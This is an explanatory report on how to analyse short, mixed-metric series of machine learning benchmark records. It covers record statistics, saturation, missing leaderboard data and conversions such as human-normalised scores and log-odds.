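# Analysing progress across machine learning benchmarks that use different metrics and have few records

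## What is a benchmark record, and what can a series of records tell us?

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The scoring rule gives results in a unit called the metric, such as points in a game or percent correct. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that a research community has to adopt the combination of data and metric as its shared way of comparing methods. The most-used version of ImageNet, perhaps the best-known benchmark in computer vision, has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and a model has to assign each image to its class. A lower error rate represents progress, but only "at the level of this particular task", as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) puts it.

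The benchmark format came out of speech recognition and machine translation. In the 1980s, with sponsorship from DARPA (the US defence research agency) and data from IBM, those fields adopted the Common Task Framework, which consisted of a public training dataset, enrolled competitors and a referee who scored their entries. Raji and colleagues write that breakthroughs remained rare, but that scores on a fixed task let researchers track small, steady improvements. They also warn against reading too much into the scores. A high score on a benchmark for "language understanding" is evidence about the tasks in that benchmark, and they argue that no finite dataset can represent the general ability that the benchmark is named after.

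A record is a result better than every earlier result on the same benchmark. Machine learning researchers usually call it a state-of-the-art (SOTA) result. Where lower is better, as with error rates, a record is a new minimum. The physicist Krug points out in *Records in a changing world* that whether a value is a record depends on all the values before it, not on a fixed threshold. A score of 76% might be a record in January but not in June, if a higher score has been reported in between. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) uses the convention that the first result is always a record.

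### From a leaderboard to a record series

Suppose eight teams submit systems to a benchmark that measures the percentage of questions answered correctly. The numbers are invented.

| Date | System | Percent correct | Record index | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | A | 60 | 1 | – |
| April 2021 | B | 57 | | |
| September 2021 | C | 70 | 2 | 10 |
| November 2021 | D | 69 | | |
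| January 2022 | E | 76 | 3 | 6 |
| March 2023 | F | 74 | | |
| June 2024 | G | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| August 2024 | H | 78 | | |

Four of the eight results are records: 60, 70, 76 and 80. A record's position in the series of records is its record index, and the step from one record to the next is a record improvement. The three improvements here are 10, 6 and 4 points.

The record series leaves out half the leaderboard, including some useful results. System D came within a point of C two months later, which suggests that C's 70% was not a fluke. System F matters more because it is the only sign that anybody was still trying during the 29 months between January 2022 and June 2024, when the record did not change. Someone who has only the record series cannot tell whether a benchmark is hard or has been abandoned. The series also cannot go down, so the fact that it rises is not informative by itself.

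### How large, and how soon

Forecasting the next record means predicting its size and its date. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) divided the task this way in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, the paper that posed the problem for machine learning. A forecaster who got both right could predict the record expected on any future date. Sports statisticians make the same division. *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* has one component for the probability that a record is broken and another for the size of the improvement. There is also a theoretical reason to separate the two. Krug explains that if every attempt is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, the timing of records follows the same law whatever that distribution is, while the record values depend on its shape.

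Recent AI models show that the wait before a record can be only loosely related to the size of the gain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. For reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, its table lists 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, alongside about a hundred other models from the same months. The record rose by 2.4 points after the shortest wait, 16 days, and by 2.0 points after the longest, 104 days. GPT-5 Pro raised it by 0.3 points after 61 days, while GPT-5.2 Pro raised it by 2.0 points after 23 days. The largest gain, 6.0 points, did follow a long wait of 96 days, but for most of the series a forecaster who knew the length of the wait would have learned little about the size of the gain.

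### Two clocks for the same progress

An analyst can plot a series of records against the record index (first, second, third) or against calendar time, and the two plots can show different patterns. By record index, the invented benchmark shows diminishing returns, with improvements of 10, 6 and then 4 points. Those improvements took 8, 4 and 29 months, so by calendar time progress sped up slightly and then nearly stopped, going from about 1.25 points a month to 1.5 and then 0.14.

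The same scores could also have come on different dates. If the three improvements had taken 10, 6 and 4 months, the record would have risen by one point a month throughout. If they had taken 10, 3 and 1 months, the pace would have risen from one point a month to two and then four. The plot by record index is identical in all these cases. Shrinking improvements per record are therefore compatible with a field that is slowing down, holding steady or speeding up, which is easy to forget when a paper reports "diminishing returns".

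The main reason to use the record index anyway is that it has predicted progress better than dates have. *Analysis of world records in speedrunning* (Sevilla, 2021) examines a competitive hobby in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Progress fell near a common line when plotted against the share of a game's records already set, but the relationship was far weaker when plotted against dates. Extrapolations by date failed to beat the zero-improvement baseline, which forecasts that the present record will not change. A regression on the record index did beat that baseline when predicting the last record of each category (a game played under one set of rules).

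Sevilla thought the plot against record index was about how much a record will fall by once somebody has put in enough effort to break it, while the plot against date was about what happens as time passes, whether or not anybody tries. On this interpretation, the index works because it is a proxy for the total number of attempts, which the date tracks poorly. This is plausible, but Sevilla drew the conclusion in a comment thread and had no count of attempts to check it against.

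The better predictor also doesn't forecast when the next improvement will happen, which is what most people want to know. It might predict an improvement of about 3 points, but a forecast for 2028 also needs a model of timing. Erdil and Sevilla built a timing model for speedrunning and combined it with their model of improvement sizes to forecast eight weeks ahead, but they forecast only sizes for machine learning benchmarks.

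### The problem, and why people want it solved

Erdil and Sevilla name two obstacles to studying AI benchmarks directly. The first is that benchmarks use different metrics, such as scores in games, the fraction of a list of tasks that a system can solve, or the number of objects it classifies correctly. There is no obvious way to average a gain of 500 game points with a gain of two percentage points. Metrics still vary. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that included a gain of 7 points on a coding index, a lead of about 90 Elo points (a rating scale borrowed from chess) on a test of office work, a fall in one error rate from 92% to 51%, and a cost of $7.09 per task.

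The second obstacle is that histories are short, and even the most-improved benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data had only 13 improvements. An analyst could study a single long series in its own unit, or pool many short series if they shared a unit. When the series are short and their units differ, the analyst has to find a common scale first and then fit a model to many benchmarks at once. Erdil and Sevilla tried their approach first on speedrunning, where every result is a time and their 25 categories held 1,731 records.

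People want the answer for two reasons, and the first is to judge the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models advance by 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index, against 6 for models without reasoning. This suggests that progress has accelerated, but the result depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four metrics and found a speed-up in three. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which was based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, but that metric had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change in slope reliably.

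The other reason is the chance of a sudden jump. Erdil and Sevilla connect it to a long dispute about whether powerful AI will arrive by "slow takeoff", in a world that weaker systems have already changed, or by "hard takeoff", abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early the result came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

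The measure works better for bridges and explosives than for benchmarks with a maximum score. In its first year the invented leaderboard rose from 60% to 76%, a rate of 16 points a year. That left 24 points, or a year and a half of progress at that rate, so even an immediate perfect score would have fallen far short of a "moderate" jump. The measure also needs a past rate, which is hard to estimate from a short history. AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 ImageNet result many people remember as a turning point, and found no jump of more than ten years in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But the past rate came from two years of competition results, so the finding is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary step.

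### Fitting a line and testing it

Most methods for drawing a trend from records start from regression. A regression line is the straight line closest to a set of points, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them. For the invented improvements of 10, 6 and 4 points, plotted in order, the line falls by 3 points per step and passes through 9.67, 6.67 and 3.67. Extended, it forecasts a fourth improvement of 0.67 points and a fifth of −2.33, which is impossible because a record cannot be worse than the one it replaces. Erdil and Sevilla fit their lines to logarithms of the improvements instead, which keeps every forecast above zero.

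A residual is an observed value minus the line's value at the same point. Here the residuals are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. They always average zero when the line's starting height isn't fixed in advance, so an analyst looks at their spread and any pattern in them. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, shows how a single wrongly recorded value can pull a line away from all the other points, especially when it lies at the far end of the horizontal axis. In a series of records, correcting one score can also change the number of points. If system E had really scored 72%, F's 74% would become a record, the improvements would be 10, 2, 2 and 6, and the slope would change from −3 to −1.2.

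A line that fits the past may still forecast badly, so analysts hold out some data, fit the model to the rest and compare its forecast with the held-out data. Fitted to the first two improvements, the line predicts that the third will be 2 points. The third was actually 4 points, so the line's error is 2, while a baseline that predicts no improvement has an error of 4. Erdil and Sevilla ran this kind of test on machine learning, leaving out the last improvement on every benchmark they used. The baseline is easy to beat in this test because the held-out value is always an improvement, so a forecast of zero is always wrong. It is much harder to beat when the forecast covers a fixed period of calendar time, because often no new record is set in that period.

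Held-out data also become a less reliable test the more often they are used. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* warns that someone who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest held-out error may have fitted the held-out data too. With only one held-out improvement per benchmark, a model could easily do best by luck. For their machine learning data, Erdil and Sevilla chose one transformation of the scores and deliberately tried no others.

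## Why do even the most-improved benchmarks have so few records?

Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, about 3.6 each. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that listed benchmark results, and ran to November 2021. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, although they put the maximum at "around 15" in the paper's introduction. "Most-improved" means only that researchers beat the record most often, so a poorly designed benchmark can have many improvements if enough people keep trying it.

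Most series are much shorter than 13. Erdil and Sevilla fitted their model to the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, which had 1,221 improvements in total, or 4.8 each on average. The other 181 benchmarks had the remaining 331, an average of fewer than two each. These 435 benchmarks probably had more results than usual. Erdil and Sevilla write that they kept benchmarks with "eight or more records", but they can't mean records in the sense used here, because 435 such series would hold at least 3,045 improvements. If they meant eight results of any kind, they had already left out the benchmarks that few people tried.

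*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider set of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and natural language processing, also from Papers with Code. Its count includes all results, whether or not they were records. Only 1,935 benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the other 49% can't have records from three dates either. To classify record series by shape, Ott and colleagues required at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, about 17% of the total.

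Several causes keep the number of records low, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Probability theory gives an exact figure for the effect of chance, under strong assumptions. Researchers have measured saturation, disuse and missing results only roughly, and have not worked out how many records each prevents. The figures for the small number of frontier models are indirect. Testing costs plausibly have an effect too, but this is a guess.

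### Records get rarer by chance alone

Suppose n teams try a benchmark one after another. All are equally good, their scores differ only by luck, and there are no ties. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, derives the expected number of records in three steps:

1. Attempt k is a record if it is the best of the first k attempts.
2. Each of those k attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/k.
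3. Adding the chances for all n attempts gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which for large n is close to ln n + 0.577.

Sabhapandit also derives the variance, which is this sum minus (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). The table gives both results for a few values of n, counting the first attempt as a record.

| Equal attempts | Expected records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
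| 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

Doubling the number of attempts adds about 0.7 records on average, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. A benchmark would need about 54 equal attempts for its expected number of records to match the average in Erdil and Sevilla's data (4.6, counting the first result), and about 675,000 for it to reach 14. But a benchmark can reach 14 records with far fewer attempts by luck. A series of 1,000 equal attempts has about a 1% chance of producing 14 or more, and the series with the most records out of 435 is likely to be one of the lucky ones.

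The formula works quite well on human lifespans, where each person makes only one attempt. Medford and Vaupel (2019), in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, used a list of 1,943 people who died between 1899 and 2014 after verified lives of at least 110 years. The record for the longest life was broken nine times, making ten records including the first. The harmonic sum for 1,943 attempts is 8.1, and Medford and Vaupel's own model, which allows for the growing number of such people, gives around 8 with a standard deviation of 2.4. They also show that if the number of attempts per year rises exponentially, the yearly chance of a record stops falling and becomes constant, at about 6.3% for their data. By the same logic, a benchmark whose number of attempts doubled every year would gain about 0.7 records a year, or seven in a decade.

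Machine learning systems improve over time, so the assumption of equal attempts is wrong. The speedrunning data show how much improvement can matter. The 25 categories average 69 records, and it would take more than 10^29 equal attempts to produce that many, so the players must have been improving. If every system were better than the one before it, every attempt would set a record. The harmonic sum is therefore a baseline for a field that is not improving. Erdil and Sevilla reject it for both of their datasets because the waits between records do not lengthen as fast as it predicts.

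In an improving field, the average benchmark would need fewer than 54 attempts to reach its 4.6 records. Selective publication lowers the number further. Ott and colleagues note that a paper's acceptance still depends heavily on whether it beats the record, so attempts that fall short are less likely to be published. A few dozen attempts or fewer would be enough to explain a typical series, but it is harder to explain why so many benchmarks get no more than that.

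### Ceilings

A benchmark's maximum score limits the size of future improvements much more strictly than their number, unless the test is small. Each new record has to add at least one correct answer, so once a system scores 95% on a test of 100 questions, at most five more records are possible. On a test of 10,000 questions, up to 500 more are possible after the same score.

Faulty questions can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

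Before the scores run out of room, the best systems may become impossible to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues studied this on 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically alike and their scores approach the ceiling. If the models are alike but still well short of the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Their saturation index uses the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, as proportions:

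- SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m), an estimate of how far chance alone might separate the two scores
- R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, the actual gap in units of that estimate
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. m is the square root of the number of test items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest benchmarks would rarely count as saturated if m were the full number of items.

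For a test with 10,000 questions, m is 100. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 80%, SE is 5 points, R is 2 and the index is 0.02. If the fifth model scores 88% instead, the index rises to 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The ranking of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of 29. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the standard error for the gap between 90% and 88% is about 0.4 points, so a two-point lead is very unlikely to be luck, yet the index rates such a benchmark as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead of its square root, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation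 bands. The index also doesn't measure how far scores are from perfect. Five models bunched at 30% would look just as saturated as five at 98%, so some of the 29 may be stagnated benchmarks on which a new kind of model could still set many records.

When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation most consistently. The finding about size is partly a result of how the index is calculated. If the test in the example had 400 questions instead of 10,000, the same scores of 90% and 80% would give an index of 0.45 instead of 0.02.

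In the raw data, saturation rose only modestly with age, and the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The figure for young benchmarks may matter more here, because if over 40% of them can no longer separate the top models within two years of release, they have had very little time to accumulate records. After accounting for age, popularity did not seem to help explain saturation, whether Akhtar and colleagues measured popularity by citations or by appearances in developers' reports.

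Several common safeguards made no clear difference either. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, but only four were private, too few to show much. Benchmarks with open-ended questions resisted saturation no better than those with multiple choice and similar closed formats (31 benchmarks against 28), and varied questions did no better than ones generated from templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49 for English-only ones. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the kinds of benchmark differed a good deal in age.

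It is unclear how far ceilings explain the short series in the older data. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record series by shape and found that 378 rose early and then barely moved. But they measured each series against its own highest result, so a benchmark that people had stopped trying would look the same as one that systems had nearly solved. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks in their 2021 sample were generally far from their best possible scores. If they are right, ceilings probably prevented few records before 2021 and have prevented more since.

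### Benchmarks that people replace or abandon

When researchers replace a benchmark with a harder version, the record index starts again at one. Ott and colleagues give the example of VQA, which tests whether a system can answer questions about images. They show record results from just five models on one test set of the first version, between October 2015 and April 2017, and VQA has since had a second version. Progress on the task can continue across versions while each version has only a short series of records.

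The usual advice for preventing saturation would shorten the series of records further. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators refresh their questions periodically and decide in advance when to retire a benchmark. This is sensible for comparing today's models, but a score on the new questions can't be compared directly with a record on the old ones unless somebody retests the old systems.

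Many benchmarks never attract enough attempts to need replacing. Among all the datasets Ott and colleagues found on Papers with Code, the most popular 10% in language and 5% in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. They also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular, and found a median of 14 papers with results for each popular dataset and 2 for each unpopular one. If each paper were one attempt, and every attempt were equally likely to be the best, the harmonic sum would give 3.3 records for the popular datasets and 1.5 for the unpopular ones. The true numbers should be somewhat higher because systems improve and papers often report several results, but even popular datasets were getting only dozens of attempts.

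It is harder to tell when a benchmark was abandoned than to count how many are unused. Ott and colleagues call a benchmark "disbanded" from the year of its last result. They found very few disbanded benchmarks before 2020 and the most in 2021. However, their data ended in mid-2022, so some of the benchmarks that seemed disbanded in 2021 may have had new results later. They also found that from 2019 a large number of language benchmarks, across many kinds of task, had no new records or no results at all.

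Researchers sometimes keep using a benchmark after it stops being useful. In graph machine learning, where models learn from networks of linked items, Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, gathered 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of datasets, 42.4% used a group of old datasets with known flaws, including Texas and Squirrel. Only one other group appeared in more papers. Yet in 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, another old dataset, no graph method beat the best known score of a plain neural network that ignores the links. Those papers added attempts but no records, at least for graph methods. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark is still in use, and a heavily used benchmark may still have few records.

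### Few new frontier models, and costly tests

Only a few organisations build models that can set a record on a general language benchmark, and each releases a limited number. Akhtar and colleagues report that most of the benchmarks in their data had scores for about five to seven recent, highly capable models. Seven models can improve the record at most six times, and only if each is better than the one before. If they were equally good and arrived in random order, the expected number of improvements would be 1.6.

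Developers also spread their tests over many benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 official reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark that appeared in every report would have had 61 opportunities for a new record in almost four years, but a benchmark needed to appear in only five reports to count as being in sustained use. The number of models is still limited when benchmarks are combined, which is one reason even Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has only 23 frontier records.

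These figures show that attempts by frontier models are scarce, but not why. Cost is probably part of the reason. At the $7.09 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6 Astra, a single run of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $3,500, before any repeats. That is trivial for a large developer, but perhaps not for a university group that wants to keep an old leaderboard up to date. The number of records this has prevented is unknown.

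### Records that nobody listed

Some of the missing records were reported in papers but never added to the data. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues drew 20 benchmark datasets at random and collected the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 citing papers, 14 reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in the whole collection. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate.

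With only fourteen papers, a standard 95% interval would put the coverage anywhere from a fifth to a half. The method may also understate coverage, because Ott and colleagues decided whether a result was a record by comparing it with the incomplete list. Suppose the listed record rises from 70% to 80%, and between those two results, unlisted papers reported 76% in March and 74% in May. Both beat the listed record of 70%, but only the 76% was a record, because it had already been reported when the 74% appeared.

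Records missing from Papers with Code are probably the largest cause of the low counts that anyone has measured. If the site captured half of all records, the true average in Erdil and Sevilla's data would be about nine records per benchmark instead of 4.6, which is still few. An omitted record also merges two improvements into a single larger one, so gaps in the data can make progress look more sudden than it was.

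Researchers often don't know the best existing result. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the graph learning papers gave at least one method a significantly lower score than another paper had already published for it. The number is somewhat inflated, because Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons and counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a margin of error. The problem was less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a leaderboard by hand, so a central list seems to help. Akhtar and colleagues found that many language model leaderboards are not updated regularly and may leave out new models, and that leaderboards for the same benchmark can use different test conditions.

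Papers with Code was the closest thing the field had to a central list. According to the online course provider Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, Facebook bought it in December 2019, and it closed on 24 July 2025. The next day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a partnership with Meta (Facebook's parent company) to replace it. *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, which also aims to replace the site, reports that the old address now leads to Hugging Face's list of trending papers and that the leaderboards are gone.

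Accounts differ on how much data was lost when the Papers with Code site disappeared. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the information that is "not fully recoverable". But Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* includes a set of evaluation tables, along with about 300,000 links between papers and code, so an analyst can still study at least part of the old record series. The site where anyone could add a result is certainly gone. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* also notes that Papers with Code accepted results reported on any platform, whereas Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its own site. That rule excludes many of the strongest models, whose developers do not release them for download.

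The closure can't explain the low counts in Erdil and Sevilla's data, which end almost four years before it. But it matters to anyone who wants to extend those series, because a record that still stood in July 2025 may have been beaten a month later, and the archived tables wouldn't show it.

Two newer projects are rebuilding parts of the list, and both use AI to read the papers. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival that a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched in May 2026. A week later it had about 3,000 evaluation results, and Niels was gradually adding more, beginning with the models in Hugging Face's software library. Starting from recent models produces a leaderboard of current performance sooner than a history of records. Ritzert's graph learning collection has about nine times as many results in a single field and plots the record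 on each dataset over time. So far it covers only papers whose source files are public, which leaves out around a fifth of the papers at the three largest machine learning conferences.

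## How can game scores, success fractions and classification counts be put on one scale?

Pooling short series of records requires a common unit, and researchers use about half a dozen conversions to get one. Each conversion assumes that certain improvements are equally large, which the scores alone can't confirm.

Some conversions only shift and stretch the scale. After such a conversion, a gain of 10 points on a benchmark is still twice a gain of 5, so only comparisons between benchmarks change. Logarithmic conversions also change the relative sizes of gains on a single benchmark. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the gains shrink from 10 points to 5, but they are equal on a logarithmic scale of error rate because the error rate halves both times. Whether this series shows diminishing returns therefore depends on the conversion.

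### Game scores relative to a human

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games, and researchers use it to test reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The games count points very differently. The Atari-playing system described in *Agent57* (2020) averaged 790 points in Breakout and about 1.5 million in Atlantis. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

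100 × (score − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score of a player that chooses its moves at random, so random play gets 0% and the reference human gets 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human 30.5 and Agent57 790.4, so Agent57 gets 100 × (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 2,739%. In Atlantis, random play scores 12,850 and the human 29,028, and Agent57 gets 9,371%.

The formula assumes that the distance from random play to the human score represents the same amount of skill in every game. It breaks down in games where the human barely beat random play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives Video Pinball scores of 15,721 for random play and 17,668 for the human. The world record is 89 million points, which the formula converts to about 4.6 million percent.

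Researchers also disagree about which human scores to use as the reference. The usual scores come from a 2015 paper on an early Atari system. Toromanoff and colleagues call them beginner-level and recommend world records instead. Measured against the usual scores, the median world record across the games is 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading system at the time, had a median of about 200% against the usual scores and 4.2% against the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), published after Agent57 had beaten the usual scores on all 57 games, also argues for world records.

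The choice of reference score can reverse the order of two games. The world records are 864 points in Breakout and 10.6 million in Atlantis. If these replace the usual human scores and the random scores stay the same, Agent57 gets 91% in Breakout and 14% in Atlantis, whereas Atlantis is the higher of the two when the usual human scores are used.

World records aren't a neutral standard either, because people set them over several hours of play, while agents usually had 30 minutes. Atlantis is so easy that a trained agent never dies, which means its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. The 14% may therefore reflect the time limit more than skill.

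The random score gets less attention, but it can matter just as much. Toromanoff and colleagues give 22,188 for random play in Atlantis, compared with 12,850 in the *Agent57* table. Using their figure with the usual human score would raise Agent57's normalised score from 9,371% to 22,027%.

Two benchmarks from 2026 use ordinary people as the reference. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 participants, who each played ten of 100 short games for two minutes per game. *AI GameStore* divides a model's score by the median human score, without subtracting a random score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of puzzle games without instructions. If the reference human needed h actions to complete a level and the agent needed a, the level score is (h/a)², so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. The score is capped for agents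 that beat the human.

The human reference for each ARC-AGI-3 level is the upper-median performer among the people who completed it, for example the third best of five. This excludes people who gave up, so the reference is more efficient than a typical participant.

*VISTA* (2026), which tests a system for playing such games, reports results on both benchmarks, but the same score means different things on each. A score of 50 on an AI GameStore game means the system earned half the median human's points, while on an ARC-AGI-3 level it means the system took about 1.4 times as many actions as the reference human.

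### Guessing and ceilings

A system that knows nothing will still get about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can put the ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI corrects for both in its analysis of the coding benchmark WeirdML V2:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

Accuracy can be rescaled by subtracting the guessing rate, then dividing by the gap between the best achievable accuracy and the guessing rate. Negative results become zero. This is the formula for the human-normalised score, with the guessing rate in place of the random player's score and the best achievable accuracy in place of the human's. If the guessing rate is 25% and the best achievable accuracy is 95%, an accuracy of 60% becomes 35/70, or 50%.

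The correction requires knowing the floor and the ceiling. WeirdML V2 comes with values for both, but most benchmarks don't. Ott and colleagues point out that the floor depends on the dataset. It is 50% for two equally common classes, but if 90% of the test images show cats, a program that always answers "cat" scores 90%. They write that it would be best to set both limits by hand for each benchmark, using trivially simple programs for the floor and expert humans for the ceiling, but the data to do this rarely exist.

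A mistake about the ceiling matters most when scores are high. With a guessing rate of 25%, an accuracy of 93% rescales to 97% if the ceiling is 95%, but to 93% if the ceiling is 98%, which more than doubles the remaining error.

### Shares of the progress so far

Because they had no floors and ceilings for thousands of benchmarks, Ott and colleagues took both limits from the record series itself. They divide each step by the distance between the first record, A, and the last, M:

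relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (M − A)

The invented leaderboard from the start of the report had records of 60%, 70%, 76% and 80%. Dividing each gain by the 20 points between the first and last records gives relative improvements of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ott and colleagues first inverted the results for metrics where lower is better. This took some work because, for 87 metrics in the data, higher values were better on one benchmark and lower values on another.

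The steps always add up to one, since together they cover the distance from A to M. A benchmark that went from 60% to 61% therefore has the same total as one that went from 60% to 99%. If a benchmark has only two records, its single improvement is always 1. Ott and colleagues used the formula to show when in a benchmark's history the biggest steps came, but it can't be used to tell which benchmark progressed more.

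A new record also rescales all the earlier improvements. If somebody reaches 90% on the invented leaderboard, the distance grows to 30 points and these improvements become 0.33, 0.2 and 0.13. This makes the formula unsuitable for testing forecasts, because an analyst who holds out the last record after dividing by M − A has already let its value into the data used for fitting.

### Log ratios for times and other positive quantities

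Times have no upper limit but have a meaningful zero, so the natural conversion is the logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new one. Cutting a record from 100 seconds to 90 gives ln(100/90) = 0.105, and so does cutting one from 1,000 seconds to 900. The result is the same whether the times are in seconds or minutes. Erdil and Sevilla measured speedrunning improvements this way.

Comparing records by log ratio assumes that equal percentage reductions are equal progress. This assumption fails when the lowest possible value is well above zero. Suppose a game contains 60 seconds of scenes that nobody can skip, and a player lowers the record from 70 seconds to 65. The log ratio is 0.07 for the full time, but 0.69 for the part that players can influence, which fell from 10 seconds to 5.

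For game scores, the ratio is new over old, and the analyst has to subtract the random score from both first because some games have zero or negative scores. In Breakout, MuZero, another Atari system, scored 864 against Agent57's 790.4. Subtracting the random score of 1.7 leaves 862.3 and 788.7, a ratio of 1.09. The ratio of their human-normalised scores is also 1.09, whichever human player is the reference, because both scores have the same denominator and it cancels. The dispute about beginners and world records therefore doesn't affect the size of an improvement measured as a log ratio, although the choice of random score does.

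Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, collected results for 62 algorithms and took logarithms because human-normalised scores still differed between games by many orders of magnitude. They used log₁₀(1 + x), where x is the human-normalised score in percent and anything worse than random counts as zero. On this scale Agent57 gets 3.4 in Breakout and 4.0 in Atlantis. Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero, but it also determines how much early progress counts, so going from 0% to 9% adds as much to the score as going from 9% to 99%.

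### Log-odds for proportions

Classification counts become comparable with success fractions once the analyst divides them by the number of items. A system that labels 4,500 of 10,000 images correctly has a proportion of 0.45. The log-odds of a proportion p are

log(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, going from 50% to 55% is an improvement of 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% is an improvement of 0.75. Near 50%, the conversion is nearly linear, with each percentage point worth about 0.04. Near 100%, the improvement is almost the same as the log ratio of error rates. Going from 98% to 99% halves the error and adds 0.70, compared with ln 2 = 0.69. Near 0%, the improvement is close to the log ratio of success rates, so going from 1% to 2% also adds 0.70.

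When improvement is measured as a difference, accuracy and error rate give the same value apart from the sign, which is convenient when some benchmarks report accuracy and others report error. With a log ratio, the magnitude also changes. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy gives a magnitude of 0.05 when calculated from accuracy and 0.69 when calculated from error.

Measuring progress in log-odds assumes that multiplying the odds of success by a given factor is the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. That seems more reasonable than treating all percentage points alike, since going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth. But it gives a lot of weight to a few items at the extremes. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so analysts often add half an item to both the correct and the incorrect counts. On a test of 100 questions,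 going from 50 correct to 51 then adds 0.04 units, while going from 99 to 100 adds 1.11, so one mislabelled question near the top can change the result more than 25 questions near the middle.

A ceiling below 100% causes the opposite problem, because raw log-odds understate progress near the ceiling. If the best achievable score is 95%, a system that goes from 90% to 94% has removed four-fifths of its avoidable errors. Its log-odds rise by only 0.55 before correction for the ceiling, and by 1.65 after it.

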